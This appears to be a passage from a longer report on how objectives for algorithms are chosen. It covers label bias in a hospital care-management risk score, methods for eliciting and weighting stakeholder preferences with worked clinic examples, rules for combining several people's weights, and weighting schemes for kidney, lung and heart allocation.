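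The label isn't the problem here, at least for deaths, because death records are among the most reliable medical data. Such inputs are more dangerous when the label is biased. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* proves that when the label is a biased proxy, adding an informative input can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Its main example is arrests, but the reasoning also applies to medical bills. If two patients had identical bills last year but one lives next to a hospital, she can get care more easily, so the same bills probably mean that she is less ill. A model trained on costs, with distance to a hospital as an input, will correctly predict higher bills for her next year and rank her above the sicker patient. The paper's rule is to leave out any input that, given the other inputs, is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions.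 Applying this rule usually requires assumptions about an outcome that nobody has measured.

Sometimes the label is a past decision. American insurers are starting to use AI to decide which treatments to cover. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Michelle Mello, co-author of a Stanford study of the practice, sees advantages in it but warns that a model trained on a system full of wrongful denials could "replicate a bad human system". A developer who tested such a model only against past decisions would count every wrongful denial it reproduced as a success.

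### Rules and audits since 2019

New York's insurance and health regulators reacted quickly. In a letter of 25 October 2019, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. Brookings later published a proposal for regulators to audit algorithms from their scores alone, by checking whether the scores match what the algorithm ought to predict, so companies would not have to reveal how their software works.

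Much of the reform in medicine since then has addressed a different fault, the use of race as an input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that do this. This would not have affected the care-management software, which never used race. Removing race can also introduce errors. Coots and colleagues point out that when hospitals dropped it from the standard estimate of kidney function, the estimate made Black patients look less healthy than they probably were. A later version replaced race with a second blood marker and was approximately right for everyone.

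Hospitals cannot rely on the US government to check these systems. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) describes insurers, doctors and hospitals as adopting AI quickly with little federal intervention. As the government narrows its requirements, Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) offers hospital leaders sample clauses for supplier contracts and an equity checklist to use before buying software.

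*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents an improved method for finding biased labels, which compares the three labels from the 2019 audit using only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A hospital could therefore test a label before building a full model, but only if someone had already recorded a better label for comparison.

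*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) returned to the care-management case with newly fitted models. Changing the label from cost to health again narrowed the racial gap considerably, by 0.47 conditions. The model trained on costs also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that the model trained on health did not show and that an audit of race alone would have missed.

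### Choosing the second measure

Every audit in this section needed a second measure to compare with the first. The care-management software passes when checked against cost. It would also pass the test in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which checks whether a model's answer changes when the researcher changes only a detail such as the patient's race, because race was not one of the software's inputs. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that an algorithm can satisfy the usual criteria of fairness between groups and still predict the wrong thing. According to the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, no automatic check will reveal a badly chosen label, so a person has to state what the algorithm should predict and then check it against that.

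*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software before use, sets three conditions for a measure of need. The measure must be independent of the label and the data used to build the label, defensible by a clinician as a measure of need, and drawn from outside the data fed to the model. If no available measure meets all three, the audit's results can inform a hospital but cannot be used to pass or fail the software.

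The 2019 audit's main measure, a count of chronic conditions, does not fully meet these requirements. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and people who get less care tend to get fewer diagnoses. The count therefore probably understated how ill the Black patients were. If so, the true gap was larger than the audit found. Blood tests are better evidence, but results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

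The audit also did not test the programme's second proxy. It showed that the software passed over sicker patients, but not that those patients would have gained more from a nurse's help than the people who got it. Coots and colleagues argue that researchers should judge medical algorithms by their effects on people, which for this programme would mean following up both patients who got a place and patients who did not.

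Stakeholders can supply the second measure, as users did in an audit of Twitter's ranking. For hospitals, this would mean asking patients about things that bills and blood tests don't cover. If patients most want to get through a working week without being exhausted, an audit that uses only hospital records won't show that a model ignores this.

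## How people's answers are turned into an objective

Patients may tell a hospital that they want to get through a working week without exhaustion, but a designer can't optimise that directly. Somebody has to decide which of the patients' wishes are ends in themselves, find a measure for each one, set the weights, and handle disagreement among patients. Decision analysts, who help organisations make complicated choices, developed methods for most of these steps decades ago, and AI designers are now borrowing them.

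### Ends, means and forgotten goals

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends starting with what people care about and then looking for options, which he calls value-focused thinking. Most people do the reverse, comparing the options in front of them before asking what they want, which he thinks is a mistake. In his example, people who draft air pollution standards usually compare parts per million of various pollutants, but if they asked stakeholders what mattered, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs. The clinic made the same mistake when it built its objective from a figure that its booking software already recorded.

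Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which people want because they lead to something else. The same wish can be either. Some students want more knowledge because it may bring a pay rise, and others because they enjoy knowing things, so a designer can't classify people's answers without asking why they want each thing.

The final objective should include only the ends people value, not the means to them. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Asset Management* illustrates this with a pipeline. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and lower repair costs, so a company that scored its options on accidents as well as on these outcomes would count the same benefits twice. Similarly, some patients want a longer appointment only because they want to understand their diagnosis. If the clinic rewards its system for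 both length and understanding, the system may lengthen appointments without improving understanding, much as the video game player in Van Roy's example settled for the ladder.

What counts as an end also depends on the decision, according to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*. To a health minister, who can also pay for vaccines and hire nurses, prompt care and good explanations are means to better health. A scheduling program can only move appointments around, so the clinic can reasonably treat prompt care and good explanations as ends for the program.

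People often leave out important objectives when they list their own. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked 84 MBA students to imagine that they were still choosing a business school and to write down everything relevant to the choice. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked those already on their own lists. Among the 62 who completed the forms correctly, students ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, 7.6 of which were missing from their own lists. The students' rankings of the objectives showed that 71% had left out at least one of their top five, and 10% had left out the most important one.

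Some of this may be an effect of the master list, since it's easy to tick a box and a prompt can make a minor thing seem important. But that can't easily explain why people ranked forgotten objectives above ones they had written down. In a follow-up study, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested several ways to help people list their objectives. People wrote longer lists, of no lower quality, when the researchers gave them the names of categories to think about, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

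The clinic therefore needs more than a single open question. It could ask patients what matters, tell them that most people forget something important, prompt them to think about the time before and after the appointment, and then show them what other patients said. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) did something similar for Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which has to find a carbon-free energy supply for its campus by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including building managers, students, staff and a member of a climate group. The interviewees brainstormed with the help of a master list, which the researchers revised as the interviews went on.

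### Finding something to measure

Each end then needs at least one outcome variable, a quantity that designers can measure. Bergup and colleagues used 11. Some were obvious, such as annual running costs in euros. They measured the energy supply's effect on everyday life on campus by the number of truck deliveries per year. Three ends, including the burden of regulation, had no natural unit, so experts scored each technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

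Shi and Knox suggest remedies for three common problems. If nothing measurable corresponds to an objective, designers can break it into more concrete parts. In place of "feeling looked after", the clinic can record whether patients see the same doctor each time and whether somebody calls them back within a day. If a system could game a measure, designers can use several at once, such as booked minutes, an exit question and a count of patients who return with the same problem. If a measure isn't available during training, designers can use something earlier in the chain of causes. For example, patients might report a week later whether they understood the doctor, but the clinic knows at once how long the doctor talked.

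The last remedy is the riskiest because it puts a means back into the objective. Shi and Knox require the objective to cover everything people care about. They draw a diagram of which variables cause which, and count a variable as covered if it is in the objective or if all of its direct causes are covered. They then use a standard algorithm to find the cheapest set of variables that meets this condition. Suppose a patient's understanding depends on how long the doctor talks and on whether an interpreter is there when needed. The clinic could leave understanding out of the objective if it included both causes, but not if it included only the length of the talk.

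This works only if the diagram is complete. If understanding also depends on whether the doctor looks up from the keyboard, but the diagram has no arrow for that, the algorithm will wrongly mark understanding as covered by the clinic. Shi and Knox's example for a self-driving car has a similar weakness. They list peak acceleration as a measure for avoiding collisions. A designer can record it without waiting for a crash, but it would also penalise a car for braking hard to avoid a child.

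### Four ways to ask for weights

Swing weighting, the method that Bergup and colleagues used, specifies the amounts being compared, whereas a question such as "how important is explanation to you?" leaves out how much explanation the clinic is offering and what would be given up for it. The interviewer asks a patient to imagine the worst version of the clinic, say 5 minutes of explanation per patient and 20 patients a day. She then chooses one of these to raise to its best level, 15 minutes or 30 patients. Her choice gets 100 points, and she scores the other improvement relative to it. If she picks explanation and gives the extra patients 50 points, dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.67 for explanation and 0.33 for the number of patients.

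These weights are valid only for these ranges. If the clinic could only raise explanation time from 10 minutes to 12, the same patient would probably prefer that it see more patients instead, even though her values had not changed. Bergup and colleagues therefore asked for weights only after they had generated 691 possible energy systems and knew the best and worst levels each objective could reach.

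In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare goals two at a time. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) applies it to a robot that plans its own missions. A stakeholder describes their preference between each pair of goals with a phrase that has a number: "equally preferred" is 1, "moderately preferred" 3, "strongly preferred" 5, "very strongly preferred" 7 and "extremely preferred" 9. In the paper's example, a stakeholder very strongly prefers safety to speed (7), extremely prefers safety to saving energy (9), and has no preference between speed and saving energy (1).

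The numbers go into a table, with the reverse comparisons as fractions, so that speed against safety is 1/7. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, a set of numbers that fits all the comparisons as well as possible. Here they are about 0.8 for safety and 0.1 each for speed and energy. The calculation also gives a measure of how consistent the answers are. Preferring safety to speed by 7 and safety to energy by 9 implies preferring speed to energy by 9/7, or about 1.3. The stakeholder said 1, which is close enough. If the inconsistency is more than a tenth of what random answers would produce on average, the stakeholder has to revise the table.

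Consistent answers can still produce a bad objective. In the example, the final formula adds 0.8 times the expected number of collisions, 0.1 times the number of time steps, and 0.1 times the energy in watt-hours. A robot minimizing this total would accept an extra collision to save nine time steps, even though its owner had called safety very strongly preferable to speed. This happens because the weights express importance in general, but the formula applies them to particular units. Wohlrab and Garlan mention that converting each quantity to a scale from "insufficient" to "good enough" would solve this, but they leave the method for finding those two points to future work. Swing weighting avoids the problem because its questions specify the range of each quantity.

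A discrete choice experiment doesn't mention importance at all. Each participant sees a series of cards describing two or more complete options, such as a 20-minute appointment in 14 days or a 10-minute appointment in 4 days, and picks one each time. The analyst assumes that each option has a value V, a weighted sum of its features, and that people usually but not always choose the option with the higher value. In the most common version, the logit model, the probability of choosing A over B is:

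P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The analyst then looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose these are 0.08 for each minute of appointment and −0.04 for each day of waiting. The longer appointment is worth 0.08 × 20 − 0.04 × 14 = 1.04 and the shorter one 0.64, so the model predicts that people will choose the longer one about 60% of the time. The ratio of the weights is often the most useful result, and here it shows that one more minute of appointment is worth two days of waiting.

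Unlike the analytic hierarchy process, the logit model allows for mistakes and changes of mind, but it rests on some strong assumptions. It assumes that adding a third option does not change the relative popularity of the first two, which is doubtful if the new one is nearly a copy of one of them. The basic version also fits one set of weights to everybody, so if half of the patients want speed and half want a long talk, the weights will describe an average that may not fit any actual patient.

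Adaptive pairwise comparison uses each answer to choose the next question. Shi and Knox start with every possible set of weights on the goals and ask a person to choose between two hypothetical outcomes. The answer rules out all the weights that would have led to the opposite choice. They pick each pair so that either answer will rule out a large share of the remaining weights, ideally half. With two goals, seven halvings locate a weight to within 0.01. With more goals, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of goals.

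### Two questions for a clinic patient

Let w be the patient's weight on explanation and 1 − w her weight on the number of patients seen. Each goal is scored from 0, the worst level the clinic would consider, to 1, the best it could reach. The value of a schedule is w times its score for explanation plus (1 − w) times its score for patients seen.

The clinic offers her a talkative schedule, which scores 0.8 for explanation and 0.2 for patients seen, and a packed schedule, which scores 0.4 and 0.8. She prefers the talkative one. So:

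0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w)

0.4w > 0.6(1 − w)

w > 0.6

That one answer rules out more than half of the possible weights. The clinic then asks her to choose between schedules scoring (0.4, 1.0) and (0.6, 0.2), and she prefers (0.4, 1.0). Hence:

0.4w + (1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w)

0.8(1 − w) > 0.2w

w < 0.8

Her weight w is between 0.6 and 0.8. The clinic could halve the range again by asking her to choose between (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.8), because she will prefer the first only if w is above 0.7.

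Shi and Knox's procedure treats every answer as final, which is efficient but lets a single mistake distort the estimate. If the patient's true weight were 0.5 and she misread the question about the talkative schedule, her later, accurate answers would bring the estimate down towards 0.6 but never below it. Because her answers would never contradict each other, the clinic would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Asking a few questions twice would help, especially if people's answers vary from day to day. The logit model can also handle an occasional mistake, but it requires more questions.

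### When goals don't simply add up

The calculation of w assumed that the value of a schedule is a weighted sum, so a good enough score on one goal can make up for any score on the other. Bergup and colleagues checked whether their stakeholders agreed by describing hypothetical energy systems, some balanced and some lopsided, and asking whether they were equally good. Most stakeholders rejected what the weighted sum implied.

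The researchers therefore used a more flexible formula, the weighted power mean:

V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ)

Each v is the value of the result on one goal, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how much a good result on one goal can make up for a bad result on another. If γ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As γ approaches 0, it becomes a weighted product, in which a zero on any goal gives the whole option a score of zero. Bergup and colleagues used 0.2. With equal weights, a clinic with values (0.9, 0.1) and one with (0.5, 0.5) both score 0.5 under the weighted sum. At γ = 0.2, the first clinic scores only 0.34.

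The choice of formula also changes what people's answers imply about their values. The patient's two answers put w between 0.6 and 0.8 with the sum, but would put it between 0.67 and 0.80 with the product. The difference is small, but a patient whose true weight was 0.63 would choose the talkative schedule under one formula and the packed schedule under the other.

The value of an improvement may also depend on the starting level, so Bergup and colleagues asked people which level of performance they valued halfway between the worst and the best. Most people cared more about improvements when performance was poor, the same diminishing returns that the logarithms represented in the theoretical models. Wohlrab and Garlan point out that no one may trade a legal requirement, such as a safety rule, against other preferences, so it has to be a fixed limit rather than a term in the sum.

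Interviews about weights can also reveal mistakes in the list of goals. One stakeholder in Bochum gave no weight to the diversity of energy sources, because a campus with more technologies would need more staff to run them. Another, who had long experience in the field, refused to weight the environmental goals and said it was hard to give general preferences using the measures offered. A designer who collected only the weights would miss these explanations.

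### Choosing between classifiers, and talking to a language model

The designers of the hospital software that selects patients for extra care have to decide how bad it is to miss a sick patient and how bad it is to refer a healthy one. In metric elicitation, a person chooses between classifiers, programs that sort cases into groups, based on the errors each would make. For example, classifier A misses 10 sick patients and wrongly refers 60 healthy ones, while classifier B misses 20 and wrongly refers 30. A doctor who prefers A accepts 30 extra referrals to avoid 10 misses, so she considers a miss more than three times as bad as a wrong referral. If she also prefers A to a classifier that misses 5 and wrongly refers 90, she considers a miss less than six times as bad.

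*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) showed that a short series of well-chosen comparisons can recover such a metric as precisely as needed, and that moderate noise in the answers has a limited effect on the result. The doctor never has to name a weight, and a real classifier could achieve every option she sees. However, the comparisons only cover errors in predicting the label, so they can't reveal that the label itself is biased, as cost was.

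Language models can elicit people's preferences through conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had models interview people about what they wanted in reading recommendations, moral judgements and rules for valid email addresses. The models asked open questions or asked about borderline cases they had made up. The researchers then tested how well a model could use the conversation to predict the person's decisions in new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled. Participants also said that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of.

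That last result makes interviews a promising way to deal with forgotten goals. They are less suited to setting weights, because they produce a transcript that another model interprets, with no explicit figure for how much explanation counts relative to waiting. An interviewer that suggests considerations can also give people concerns they didn't have before. The clinic might use a model to interview patients about what matters and then use swing weighting or pairwise choices to set the weights.

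### Combining several people's weights

Suppose that the clinic has asked three people about the talkative and packed schedules. Their weights on explanation are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1.

| | Weight on explanation | Value of talkative schedule | Value of packed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patient B | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Person on the waiting list | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
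| Mean | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The mean weight is 0.57, below the 0.6 at which the talkative schedule becomes better, so an objective with the mean weight selects the packed schedule. In a vote, the talkative schedule would win by two to one.

The mean reflects how strongly people feel. The person on the waiting list would lose 0.5 from the talkative schedule, more than the 0.4 that the two patients would gain between them. A minority with a lot at stake can therefore outweigh a majority that cares less. But this is only fair if 0.5 means as much on one person's scale as on another's, and no elicitation method can establish that. People can also gain by exaggerating. If Patient B claims a weight of 1.0, the mean rises to 0.67 and she gets the talkative schedule. The person on the waiting list can't undo this even by claiming 0, which would lower the mean only to 0.63. Wohlrab and Garlan,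 who recommend a mean in which some stakeholders may count for more than others, say this kind of over-rating is an unsolved problem.

The median, the middle value when all the answers are in order, is much harder to manipulate. Here it is 0.7, which selects the talkative schedule. Patient A can't raise it by claiming 1.0, and the person on the waiting list can't lower it by claiming 0. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends medians for setting numerical thresholds, such as the most bias that people would accept in software that screens job applications, because they limit the influence of outliers and strategic voters. But the median ignores how far outlying answers are from the rest, even when people have good reasons for giving them. It also works badly with several goals. If three people each care about only one goal, and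 each about a different one, the median weight on every goal is zero.

If people can rank options but not put numbers on them, designers can use the Borda count. With three options, each person's favourite gets two points, the next gets one, and the last gets none. Suppose three patients rank the talkative schedule first, a mixed schedule second and the packed schedule last, while two people on the waiting list rank the mixed schedule first, the packed one second and the talkative one last. The mixed schedule wins with seven points, against six for the talkative one and two for the packed one, although three of the five people would have chosen the talkative one. The Borda count protects people from the outcome they consider worst, and a project to distribute donated food used it for this kind of compromise between groups. People can also manipulate it. If the three patients falsely rank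 the mixed schedule last, the talkative one wins.

Voting theorists test rules like these against axioms, which are properties that a fair rule ought to have. Under the majority criterion, an option that more than half of the people put first should win, and both the mean and the Borda count can violate this. Pareto efficiency rules out an outcome if another is at least as good for everyone and better for somebody. Bachmann and colleagues note that this is a weak protection, since an outcome that is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else can satisfy it. Anonymity requires a rule to treat everybody's answers alike, so it forbids giving more weight to the people whom a system affects most. A company that ignores everyone's answers also satisfies it.

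Bachmann and colleagues also suggest using the axioms to test finished systems. A developer could produce results with and without the stakeholders' input and count how often all the stakeholders prefer the results produced without it. They also suggest evaluating many decisions together. If the clinic chose a schedule by majority vote every day, the person on the waiting list would lose every day. Under a proportional rule, the third of people who want the packed schedule would get it about one day in three, and nobody would need to choose a single value for w.

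People may also agree more once they hear each other's reasons. Wohlrab and Garlan propose three rounds in which stakeholders give their priorities anonymously, read the others' reasons, and then revise their answers or explain why they won't. They measure agreement with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no overall pattern. For the five people who ranked the three schedules, it is 0.28, so the clinic would need more discussion. Wohlrab and Garlan had not yet tried the method on a real project when they published it.

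It is not obvious which stakeholders to invite. Bergup and colleagues ranked 691 energy systems for each of their 11 stakeholders and found no system that was best for everybody. The stakeholders fell into clusters with similar rankings, but these did not match the researchers' initial groups, such as managers, staff and students. A sample of 11 people is too small to show much about campuses in general. Still, a designer who let one representative speak for each group might have missed the real disagreements.

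### Letting participants shape the objective itself

All of these rules combine people's wishes for themselves. People may also have views on how the clinic should treat others, for instance that no group of patients should do much worse than another. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, by Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, studies what happens when participants can express such views. Usually, when resources are divided, people report how much they value each item, and the designer decides what to maximise, typically the sum of those values. In the participatory approach, people also report how much weight to give each objective in a set the designer offers. Each person's weights define a personal objective, and the designer maximises the sum of these.

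Their main case is dislike of inequality. Person i's objective is:

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (average amount by which others are ahead) − βᵢ × (average amount by which others are behind)

Here uᵢ is what the person gets from their own share, αᵢ is how much they mind being worse off than others, and βᵢ is how much they mind being better off.

Suppose that the clinic has two sites that share a visiting specialist. Having the specialist full time is worth 10 to the north site and 9 to the south site, and part-time access is worth proportionally less. The plain sum of the sites' values is highest, at 10, when the specialist is always at the north site. If every α and β is 0.1, each unit of inequality takes 0.2 off the sum of the sites' own objectives, so that sum is only 8 for this arrangement. The sum of the objectives is highest when the north site gets 47% of the specialist's time, which gives each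 site a value of 4.74. This change lowers the plain sum from 10 to 9.47 and raises the sum of the objectives from 8 to 9.47.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss can't be very large when people dislike inequality only slightly. In this example, it could never exceed a third of the total, however much the south site valued the specialist. The limit on the proportion lost doesn't depend on the number of people, but when a designer imposes fairness as a strict rule, the proportion lost can approach the whole total as the number of people grows. The difference arises because people who mildly dislike inequality give something up only if somebody else values it nearly as much.

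A single person can still lose a great deal. The north site's share of the benefit fell from 10 to 4.74, although the total hardly changed. Shirali and colleagues show that with n people, one can end up with close to 1/n of what they would otherwise have had, even when everyone's dislike of inequality is small. This can happen when everybody wants the same things and one person had been getting nearly all of them by a narrow margin. It is partly a matter of opinion whether this is a drawback of the participatory approach or a fault in the original allocation, and Shirali and colleagues lean towards the second.

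The gain is also weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from scoring two allocations by the participants' stated objectives, and one of the two is by definition the best possible on that measure, so the gain can never be negative. It also depends on honest answers, since the south site could in some cases get more of the specialist's time by exaggerating how much it minded being behind. Participants can weight only the objectives that the designer offers them, so a clinic would still need to ask its patients open questions first.

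## Elicitation studies in organ allocation

Organ transplantation is a harder version of the clinic's problem because there are never enough organs for everyone who needs one. According to American Heart Association figures in Utah Business (2026), American surgeons now perform about 4,500 heart transplants a year, more than ever before, but over 3,700 people were on the waiting list in 2025. The goals of allocation also conflict. The patient closest to death may live only a short time after the operation, while a fitter patient might gain many more years but could die waiting. A heart doesn't last long outside the body, so a nearby patient is the safer choice, but someone further away may need it more. Any rule for ranking patients implies a weight for each goal, even if nobody has written the weights down.

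### Kidney exchange: weights that break ties

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative willing to donate one, but the kidney is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such patients can swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets often tie. For example, if one patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients with blood type B have type A donors, only one of the type B patients can get a kidney. Real exchanges use weights that a committee sets, often in an ad hoc way. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to use ordinary people's views to break such ties.

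The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four attributes that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most popular attributes to consider were age (80 people), health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53), and general health (44). Having dependents came next, with only 18, so they kept the first three. Their instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

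Another 289 people then decided which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and every participant saw all the pairs. The researchers turned the choices into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score p such that:

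P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logit model in different notation, with e^V as the score. Four of the eight patients show the range of the results.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 70 | heavy | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

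The top score is more than four times the next, which means that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. The ratio doesn't measure how much more people value the first patient's life, because a large majority can share a very slight preference.

Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores affect how many people got a kidney, because they had not asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. Their program finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. In five-year simulations of an exchange, it matched about 62% of pairs, the same as the standard program. But the standard program matched all eight kinds of patient about equally often, while the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind.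 The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, so estimating the scores more precisely would not have been worth the effort here.

Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB. An elderly heavy drinker who was easy to match lost almost nothing, while one with type O blood lost a good part of his chance of a match. Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. The researchers gave patients, donors and surgeons no special role in the survey and did not tell participants how dangerous skin cancer in remission is.

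### Lungs: weights in daily use

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American allocation rules, used to sort lung candidates into ranked categories, and no candidate could move above anyone in a higher category. OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* proposed combining all the factors into a single score. OPTN introduced this Composite Allocation Score on 9 March 2023, and Jiang, Alderete and colleagues (2026) measure its effects from that date on people who need lungs and another organ together.

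The score for allocating donor lungs is a weighted sum. The Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) lists 25 of the 100 points for expected survival on the waiting list and 25 for expected survival after a transplant. The other 50 are for the candidate's biology (such as a hard-to-match blood type), access for groups such as children, and how easily the lungs can reach the patient.

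OPTN drew on two kinds of evidence for the weights. According to UNOS, the contractor that ran the system, analysts fitted a model to thousands of past allocations to infer the trade-offs in the old policy. This is a form of revealed preference, but it recovers the trade-offs of a policy OPTN was trying to improve. The second kind came from a public exercise in August 2020 that used the analytic hierarchy process (OPTN 2020), and it informed the weights but did not determine them. Participants compared attributes such as blood type and distance, and, as with the robot's safety and speed, the questions specified no amounts. Valapour et al. report that repeated rounds of analysis produced a weight of 15% for candidate biology, but that the lung committee still wanted further work.

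*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the results, reports that the new score appears to have improved access for women, short people and some patients with antibodies against many donors. People with type O blood are still at a disadvantage, and lungs now travel further.

Distance led to a dispute about the weights in the lung allocation score. In November 2025 the OPTN board voted, as an emergency action, to raise the weight on ease of placement from 10% to 15% and cut the others proportionally. *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, gives shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance with the rules as the reasons. A change of five percentage points can reverse a ranking. For example, if candidate A is far away and earns 20% of the placement points and 60% of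 all other points, while candidate B is nearby and earns 90% and 50% respectively, A leads by 56 to 54 under the original weights and B leads by 56 to 54 under the new ones.

The board acted against the unanimous advice of its lung committee. In a letter that 17 other patient groups supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that there had been no clear plan for public comment and cited modelling that predicted more deaths among the hardest-to-match candidates. A study described by Respiratory Therapy found that patients with type O blood lose priority when distance counts for more. The change still took effect in May 2026. OPTN had spent years consulting people about the weights, but the board did not have to consult them again before changing the result.

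### Hearts: asking about results

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, think that projects like these ask the wrong question, because they ask people how to hand out organs, such as whether one patient should go before another or whether blood type matters more than distance. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people what the whole system should achieve, and left an algorithm to work out which patients to choose. This is Keeney's distinction between ends and means. Dickerson and Sandholm applied it to kidney exchange in 2015, but only to the design of the policy, not to the questions put to people.

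The researchers worked with clinical experts to choose six measures of a heart allocation system:

- the average number of years of life that a recipient gains compared with staying on the waiting list;
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive for a year after joining the list;
- the share of patients on the list who get a transplant within a year;
- the transplant rate for people from the most deprived communities;
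- the transplant rate for people who are hard to match, because they have type O blood or antibodies against more than half of donors;
- the average distance that a donor heart travels.

Each question described two hypothetical systems by these six figures. In one example, option B provides 10.4 life years per heart, compared with 9.7 for option A. Its waiting-list survival rate is 67.4% instead of 53.5%, which means 692 fewer deaths a year. But each year it performs 95 fewer transplants within 12 months of listing, and its transplant rate for deprived communities is 57.2% instead of 62.6%. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

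### Cutting and sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures, each rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. They prove that if they assumed only that more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of goals.

Their algorithm begins with a cutting-plane method, which uses each answer to rule out weights, as the two questions for the clinic patient did. The method quickly shrinks the region of possible weights but can stall once the region is small, and no one can predict how many questions it will need to reach a given accuracy. The algorithm therefore asks at most 30 questions this way.

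If the weights are still uncertain, the algorithm starts sieving, which relies on a property of weighted sums. Suppose there are only two goals, and the person may choose any pair of scores whose squares add up to 1. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 will like (0.92, 0.39) best, and those two scores are in the same proportion as the weights. Finding a person's favourite profile therefore reveals their weights. With six goals, the algorithm begins with millions of profiles and discards those that earlier answers have ruled out. It then asks the person to rank a small random sample by comparing two profiles at a time, and uses the ranking to discard every profile that it can show to be no better than the current favourite. It repeats this until few enough remain to compare directly.

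The sieve has a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions, but on its own it would need over 100 to reach high accuracy. In tests on simulated people, the combination used fewer questions than either method alone. It used about as many as the best existing method, and its error was 30% lower when the answers were noisy.

### What 26 people wanted

The 26 participants who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Averaging their weights gave the following objective.

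| Measure | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Waiting-list survival | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, deprived communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance travelled | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

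Dividing each weight by its range converts the weights into trade-offs. One extra life year per heart is worth 0.37/17, or about 0.022, and one percentage point of waiting-list survival is worth 0.28/50, or 0.0056. On average, these participants would give up nearly four points of survival on the list for one more life year per heart. The standard deviations measure how much they disagreed. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few participants must have cared a lot about this goal and most very little.

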